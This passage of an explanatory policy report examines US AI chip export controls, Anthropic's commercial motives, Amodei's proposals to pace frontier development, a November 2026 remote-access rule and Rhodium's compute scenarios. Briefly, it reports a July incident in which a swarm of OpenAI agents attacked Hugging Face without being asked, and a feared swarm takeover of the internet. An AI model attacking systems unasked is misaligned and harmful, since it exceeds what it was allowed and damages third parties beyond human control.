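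The Chinese state newspaper Global Times is harsher, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

### What a developer gains from controls

The main commercial gain comes from the lag between American and Chinese models. A company that sells access to a closed model can charge a high price until a free model is as good. In 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models followed the American ones by about six to eight months, so a model released in January faced a free equivalent by the end of summer. Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would let developers charge high prices for longer. A developer would profit from a steady lead without any compounding, so it would have a reason to want controls even if it thought the theory about AI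 research was wrong.

At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese rival, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). If so, controls protected little of its revenue then. Chinese competition became a more serious threat in July, when Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost.

Controls also leave more chips for American buyers, though not many more. If Nvidia sold China a million H200s and memory limited how many chips it could make, those H200s would use six million stacks of HBM, enough for 750,000 B200s at eight stacks each. That many B200s would add about 8% to the 23 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship in 2026. By the same method, the fewer than 45,000 H200s that Nvidia actually sold China in the quarter to July reduced the 2026 supply for other buyers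 by less than half a percent. Anthropic would share any gain with Nvidia's other customers.

A national-security role has been worth less to Anthropic than critics might expect. In October 2025, according to the news-summary site AllMind AI, Amodei cited a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department as evidence of his company's cooperation with the government. That is little more than one day's revenue at the $65 billion a year Anthropic was earning by August 2026. By then the relationship had collapsed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after a dispute over whether the Pentagon could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

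Anthropic has more to gain from its share listing. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* put the expected value of the listing above $2 trillion. Buyers at that price need to believe that nobody will soon give away a comparable product. The compounding-lead argument would help reassure them, because it implies that whoever is ahead will stay ahead. But the listing can't be the original motive, because Amodei was already calling for chip controls in October 2024, when Anthropic was much smaller.

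### What it costs them

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or another restricted country. In his Senate testimony that December, Chhabra said that this put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest" and that, to his knowledge, no other leading developer had done as much. He gave no figure for the lost revenue. He also asked Congress to consider similar restrictions for the whole sector, which would remove the advantage that Anthropic's rivals gained by continuing to sell. The ban cost Anthropic revenue, but it also helped protect its product by making it harder for Chinese developers to distil Claude.

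Anthropic has also lost customers because of its warnings. In June 2026 Washington barred foreign nationals from using its newest models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to take them offline for nearly three weeks. Critics said Anthropic had helped bring this on itself by talking so much about danger. According to a Financial Times count reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), about 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A company that wanted export controls only to hurt its competitors would be unlikely to choose to be the first harmed by them.

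Anthropic also depends on suppliers that lose sales because of the export controls it supports. In November 2025 Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy computing capacity built on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic continued to support controls after the announcement. Chhabra urged senators two weeks later to keep the H200 out of China, and in January Amodei compared selling such chips there to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

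Anthropic's lobbying for export controls is some evidence of conviction, because OpenAI and Google gain just as much from weaker Chinese rivals while Anthropic takes most of the anger. A purely selfish company might have left the lobbying to others. Anthropic may also think, though, that a reputation for principle helps it hire researchers and win cautious customers.

### Where the other developers stand

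Anthropic's basic position on chips was not unusual. When the Trump administration asked for public comments on its AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested giving China the leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Anthropic did not need a special motive to share the industry's public position.

The companies divided more visibly over open-weight models in July 2026, after Kimi K3 appeared and officials began to consider restrictions on Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Although Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, they joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic didn't sign, and some observers accused it of wanting a ban on open models to protect its commercial position, according to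 PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He asked instead for chip controls, action against large-scale distillation and safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Business models explain only part of this pattern. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can favor free models without undercutting its main business. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, sells access to closed models and has the same reason to fear free ones. Yet it signed the letter only days after Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the two companies as jointly warning Washington about powerful open models. OpenAI had also condemned distillation. Signing was perhaps easy for OpenAI, since the letter didn't commit it to anything on chips or its own models.

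### Nvidia's interest, and the think tanks

The charge applies at least as well to Nvidia, which sells the chips and opposes controls. In the summer of 2025 it hoped to ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 chips a quarter, which would have added roughly 4 to 10% to its revenue. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to support open models, because a company that downloads a Chinese model still needs chips to run it. James reports in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said American firms should be free to use such models.

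By 2026 Nvidia could sell everything it made, so Chinese revenue mattered less to it than the chance that Huawei would become a global competitor. Huang told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025 that the Diffusion Rule would force Nvidia to "retreat from the rest of the world" and that Huawei was already stepping in. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the general form of this view as "flood the zone", which means exporting American technology so widely that it becomes the world's standard. This is a serious position in security policy that also matches Nvidia's sales plan.

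The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Chip controls fit this theory awkwardly, because one American industry gains from them and another loses. If either side captured policy in 2025, it was more likely Nvidia's. The administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, reversed its ban on the H20 and then allowed the H200, all against Anthropic's advice. Sacks, who defended the H200 decision, is a venture capitalist, so he also had interests in the technology industry.

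The charge of financial interest also extends to the researchers whose estimates both sides quote. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of the China argument to the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and many of whose members came from industry. In 2021 the commission called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and closer ties between the Defense Department and commercial AI suppliers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long interest in AI risk, paid to set up CSET and has funded work at RAND. The American Conservative notes that Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and her brother Dario is chief executive. On the other side, chip companies fund the Semiconductor Industry Association,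 and big general think tanks take corporate donations.

These connections are a reason to check a think tank's assumptions, but the published estimates of Chinese chip output include the calculations behind them. When IFP, CFR and Epoch AI disagreed about Huawei, readers could see that they had counted different chips. A foundation that fears AI might prefer researchers who share its fears, which could bias the choice of questions even if every answer is honest.

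### What a motive can show

Whether a compute advantage compounds depends on how far AI can replace experiments, how fast ideas get harder to find and how quickly they leak. Anthropic's revenue doesn't affect any of these. People who sell neither chips nor models have also made the main arguments on both sides. Jake Sullivan has argued for strict controls, and Jeffrey Ding has argued against Anthropic's case for them.

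A motive does matter when a reader has to take somebody's word. Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen team had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in 44 days. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, the behaviour of an ordinary busy user, so only a company with the account records could recognise it as a campaign. Several claims in the debate have this weakness, though some are easier to check than others:

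| Claim | Who holds the data | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's campaign against Claude | Anthropic | Little without the account records |
| Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Anthropic | Targets could confirm the attacks, but not AI's share of the work |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 | Anthropic | METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence |
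| Anthropic almost never loses deals to Chinese rivals | Anthropic | Surveys of what businesses buy |
| 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips reached China | SemiAnalysis | Trade statistics, which support part of the total |

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's commercial interest would push its figures on research speed up or down. A big speed-up impresses investors and strengthens the case for chip controls. But the company's own safety policy would require it to add safeguards if the pace doubled, so it also has a reason to report a speed-up just short of that. In November 2026 it gave the public a cautious answer about this threshold, and a day later it gave investors a bolder one. Someone who expects Anthropic always to exaggerate would misread the cautious answer.

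METR's study therefore matters a great deal, and critics have attacked METR too. The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy has partly funded METR. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's record is better than this suggests. Its reviews had faulted Anthropic's staff survey and questioned the company's verdict on the warning threshold. But Gyges is right about access. Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of it the public could read, and even an honest evaluator can't correct for evidence that the company withholds.

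## September to December 2026: slower development, the remote-access rule and the forecasts that followed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the best-known advocate of chip controls, began asking American AI developers, including his own company, Anthropic, to slow down. In May Anthropic had hoped that American developers would use their chips to pull further ahead of China, but by the autumn Amodei wanted a lead large enough that they could give up some of it to work on safety. In November, after a scandal at Nvidia, the Trump administration granted one of his requests by restricting the rental of advanced chips to Chinese companies.

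### A lead to spend

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and he feared that developers would lose the ability to understand and control their systems. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

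He wanted developers to take longer to make each model safe and outside evaluators to check their work, but he didn't want training to stop. He thought even an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

But he also thought the United States could not slow down as much as it liked. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises the argument that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects could pull ahead if democracies slowed any further. On this argument, each month that controls add to the lead is another month that American developers can spend on safety.

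Amodei repeated his old requests for a new reason. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop China from buying powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, to act against smugglers, and to restrict Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted action against unauthorised distillation and a lead "as large as possible", nearly the same words Jake Sullivan had used in 2022. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes his prediction that these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

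The lead Amodei described was too short for the slowdown he wanted. In November he wrote that American laboratories were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, while the safety work might need a year or two. To get that time, the United States would need a longer lead, an agreement with China, or a way to slow down that also slowed China. He asked for a longer lead and, with less confidence, an agreement.

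Slowing down also weakens the mechanism that was supposed to make the lead grow. If American developers deliberately hold back the feedback from AI into AI research, their lead depends less on that feedback and more on keeping chips away from China. The argument for controls survives, but it now rests on the United States being afraid to run this feedback loop at full speed and unable to trust China to hold back, rather than on winning by running the loop fastest. Rhodium Group similarly argues that if full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down in parallel.

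### A wait before each model helps build the next

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace development. The speed limit bears most directly on compounding. A developer that had built a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

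Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every four months, and each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before. With a 90-day wait, the laboratory spends three of every four months working with its previous model, so its research runs at 75% of the speed it would have reached without the wait. With a 60-day wait, it runs at 83%. If each model doubled the speed of research, the 90-day wait would reduce it to 63%. The wait slows research only slightly while AI contributes little, and slows it more as the feedback gets stronger. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

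The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the delay in more detail. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up a substantial part of a 6-to-12-month lead, but not all of it.

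Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid automation would cause delays of about two and four weeks. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. But its researchers kept working in the meantime, and Lifland estimates from his model that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate.

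Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. They may be substantial for a single company competing with Google and OpenAI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Amodei wants a law because it would remove this competitive disadvantage among American companies.

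The waiting period would not bind Chinese companies, so if a developer sold a new model to the public during the wait, Chinese researchers could use it for their own AI research before the developer was allowed to. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies, but resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. To work as intended, the wait would probably have to cover public release as well, or come with much better checks on who the customers are.

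### Whether China would overtake a slower America

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would also slow Chinese laboratories, because they benefit from following American ones. Most people assume instead that China would keep its pace and eventually take the lead. The article compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. They save effort by distilling American models, copying methods that American companies have already proved, and buying the same training data months later at a fraction of the price.

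The estimate starts from the present gap of about six or seven months. IFP calculated that the leading American laboratories had about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting rented chips, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It attributed the difference of about half a year between the two gaps to distillation. On that basis, Chinese laboratories that could no longer learn from American ones would be 13 or 14 months behind.

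(The simple model of a steady lead, with compute growing fourfold a year, would turn 16 times the compute into 24 months. But that model leaves out better algorithms, which help a follower to catch up. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year in both countries, the same ratio is worth about 13 months, which matches IFP's figure.)

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. If American companies finished models as fast as before but released them six months later, Chinese laboratories would also lose about six months of material to learn from, and the gap might stay the same or even widen. If the government instead limited companies' research compute, they would lose part of the lead but probably not all, because each step up in ability takes several times more compute than the last. Halving American compute would shorten the lead by three to six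 months, depending on whether algorithms are included. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

That would make Amodei's condition less strict, since American developers could slow down by more than their measured lead. But the conclusion depends on the compute advantage that controls are meant to protect. If China had as many chips as the United States, its laboratories would need American models much less.

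The estimate also depends on how well Chinese laboratories can still copy American models. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If so, delaying releases would slow China less than ChinaTalk expects, because there would be less copying left to prevent. But a company that hides a model's reasoning can't hide the code the model writes or the tools it uses on a customer's computer. Chinese laboratories can test that code automatically and train on what works. Coding may therefore be the hardest part of the lead to protect, and it is also the ability that matters most for automating AI research.

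Lifland disagrees with Amodei for a different reason. He thinks developers need many years, not one or two, to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and no plausible lead over China would last that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. He therefore treats controls as a fallback, while Amodei puts them first. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

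Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the United States has a bigger margin than Amodei allows. He argues that Chinese laboratories are good at following, but that it is less clear they would push the frontier far on their own. If that is right, the United States could stop for longer than the measured lag suggests. Nobody has tested this claim, because Chinese laboratories have always had someone to follow.

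Both governments disliked the September essay. Trump called the campaign to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang made a more substantial objection, that Amodei says slowing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation but asks Washington in the same essay to hold China back. The two aims can coexist, since the United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. But Moscow had an arsenal to bargain with, and China has less reason to accept limits that leave it permanently second.

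### From the midterm elections to the rule

Amodei's essays were only one cause of the November rule. On 3 November the Democrats won the midterm elections decisively. According to Rhodium Group, their leaders presented the result as a verdict on corruption around the president and on an overly powerful technology lobby. Within a week, leaked reports linked Jensen Huang to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Commerce Department had been investigating for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers.

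Further reports alleged that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and that a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List had stalled for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others were pressing for it. If the reports are accurate, enforcement was a bigger weakness than the thresholds. BIS added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities to the list on 23 November, after the story had become public.

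Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board. David Sacks suggested that Huang's support for open-source AI had partly motivated the accusations, and called his departure a win for Anthropic's allies. On 26 November Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Trump had intervened to reinstate Huang after a sharp fall in the market. In early December Huang testified before Congress. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* relays reports that Huang mostly said he did not know or could not recall.

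In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) blamed the government as well as the company. They argued that Washington can't claim that it wants to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China can use.

### A limit on rented chips

The biggest of those loopholes was remote access. On 15 November, days before Trump left to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, BIS published an interim final rule, a type of rule that can take effect before the agency addresses public comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. It took effect on 19 November.

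Its main provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, restricts remote access by Chinese companies and sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s. That is small for a leading developer, but 750 H100s could complete the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months. A developer below the threshold could still build a model of that size slowly, but would struggle to keep up with current models.

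A threshold on total computing power gives companies a reason to split their use among several tenants. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* estimated in October that Chinese companies could access nearly a million H100 equivalents in foreign data centres, mainly in South-East Asia. More than 1,300 tenants, each just under the threshold, could together use all of that capacity. The rule will therefore work only as well as officials and data-centre owners can identify who is really behind each tenant.

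The rule also has three other parts:

- Exporters now need licences for five more countries, mostly in South-East Asia, from which chips are especially likely to reach China.
- Chinese chip designers face tighter limits on using foreign foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs.
- BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after it had stopped enforcing it.

Lawyers dispute whether BIS has the authority to control remote access. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. A company in Shanghai that rents processors in Malaysia receives none of these, only the results of its calculations. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the law, which suggests that its sponsors thought the existing wording was unclear. BIS can reply that the chips fall under its jurisdiction wherever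 they are, and that a control is pointless if a buyer can use the chips without possessing them.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, gives the rule's only aim as preventing Chinese companies from circumventing existing restrictions. It doesn't mention AI that improves AI, though it would have been a good place to do so if the bureau had adopted the compounding-lead argument. "Super intelligence" in the title is the administration's name for AI, a term it also applies to chips and servers.

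Bessent, whose department helped write the remote-access rule, has warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and Amodei wrote in September that he agreed. But a government can fear a Chinese lead without believing that leads compound. As with the Diffusion Rule, officials took a step that advocates of the compounding-lead argument wanted, but gave other reasons for it.

### Who loses access first

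The rule could greatly reduce the compute available to Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's October estimates imply that rented chips made up between a third and a half of their total. If they lost all the rented chips, their lag would grow by roughly two to six months. The actual loss will be smaller, because some customers will stay below the threshold, some may get licences and some will find ways around the rule.

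The remote-access rule should hurt small laboratories that rented most of their compute abroad more than it hurts large companies. Tencent and Alibaba already had American clearance to buy H200s, and Alibaba also designs its own chips. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports now hurts such companies more, so they may press it harder to relent. Small laboratories have fewer alternatives, as Zhipu's earlier delays suggest.

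Any effect on the models will take longer to appear. A training run takes about three months, and Chinese companies will have trained some of the models they release this winter on chips rented before the rule. If testers find no change in the lag by early 2027, they will have learned little about whether the rule works.

### Rhodium's two scenarios

On 2 December Rhodium Group published two scenarios for the years to 2030, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In one, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. The ratio peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027, then falls by 2030 to 5 to 1, or to 3 to 1 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

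In the other scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. This doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the gap is 17 times if Chinese production grows slowly, but 5 times if it grows quickly.

The table converts these gaps into months in two ways. The first counts only growth in compute, at fourfold a year. The second adds algorithmic progress that cuts the compute needed to a third each year in both countries. Both rates are illustrative, and the figures leave out distillation.

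| Scenario | Compute gap | Lag, compute only | Lag, with better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, 2027 | 7 times | 17 months | 9 months |
| Deal, 2030, slow Chinese production | 5 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| Deal, 2030, fast Chinese production | 3 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| Enforcement, 2027 | 12 times | 22 months | 12 months |
| Enforcement, 2030, slow Chinese production | 17 times | 25 months | 14 months |
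| Enforcement, 2030, fast Chinese production | 5 times | 14 months | 8 months |

The range for the American compute lead over China in 2030 looks much wider under enforcement, from 17 times down to 5, than under a deal, from 5 down to 3, partly because the lead is expressed as a ratio. If American compute in 2030 is 100 in every case, China has about 6 with enforcement and slow chip production, 20 with either fast production or a deal, and 33 with both. Fast production and a deal are therefore each worth about 14 to China, with or without the other. The ratio moves more under enforcement because China starts from so little compute.

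Enforcing every control while Chinese factories succeed would leave the same fivefold gap in 2030 as making a deal while they fail. Enforcement still helps in either case, most of all in 2027, before new Chinese factories can make much difference. People who expect full RSI within a year or two should therefore care a great deal about remote access and smuggling, while people who expect it after 2030 should care at least as much about chipmaking equipment.

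In the scenarios, doubling the gap in 2027 would add three to six months to the lead, about as much as Lifland expects a 60-to-90-day wait to use up. On these figures, strict enforcement would roughly offset the lead lost during Amodei's waiting period, but not during the extra year or two of delay he thought would greatly reduce the risk.

Rhodium thinks both enforcement and a deal would first require Washington to stop Chinese companies from renting or smuggling chips without supervision. Otherwise, the companies would have little reason to accept a deal that offered supervised access. Rhodium expects neither scenario to happen in full. Fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives at the White House will probably keep Washington from committing to either, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance.

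### Retaliation and the next controls

China can retaliate if the US fully enforces its chip controls. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by NDTV, points out that Beijing now has stronger ways to do so, such as limits on rare earths, and that American data centres rely on many Chinese components. Controls meant to preserve the American compute advantage could therefore slow data-centre construction in the US, which contributes at least as much to that advantage as the controls do.

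The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) looks at the companies instead, and compares the Chinese market's hold on Huang to that of the One Ring in Tolkien's novels. Much of the information needed to enforce the controls belongs to companies that lose sales when the controls work. The remote-access rule adds the owners of foreign data centres to this group.

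Mowshowitz reports that in Part 2 Amodei also asked Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The MATCH Act is the most relevant to Rhodium's 2030 figures because it targets the machines that would let Chinese production grow. Nick Brown, a co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told ChinaTalk that China imported about 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two thirds of ASML's exports of them. These are the most advanced lithography machines China can still buy. He thinks that at that rate China could come close to American AI chip output, or even match it, within a decade.

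Brown wants to cut off the machines and their servicing to keep the American advantage into the 2030s, which he says would buy time to deal with increasingly powerful AI. He thinks a gradual, long-term restriction would be less likely than a sudden one to provoke another crisis over rare earths. But a gradual restriction gives China more time to import machines, and those already in its factories will keep printing chips for years.
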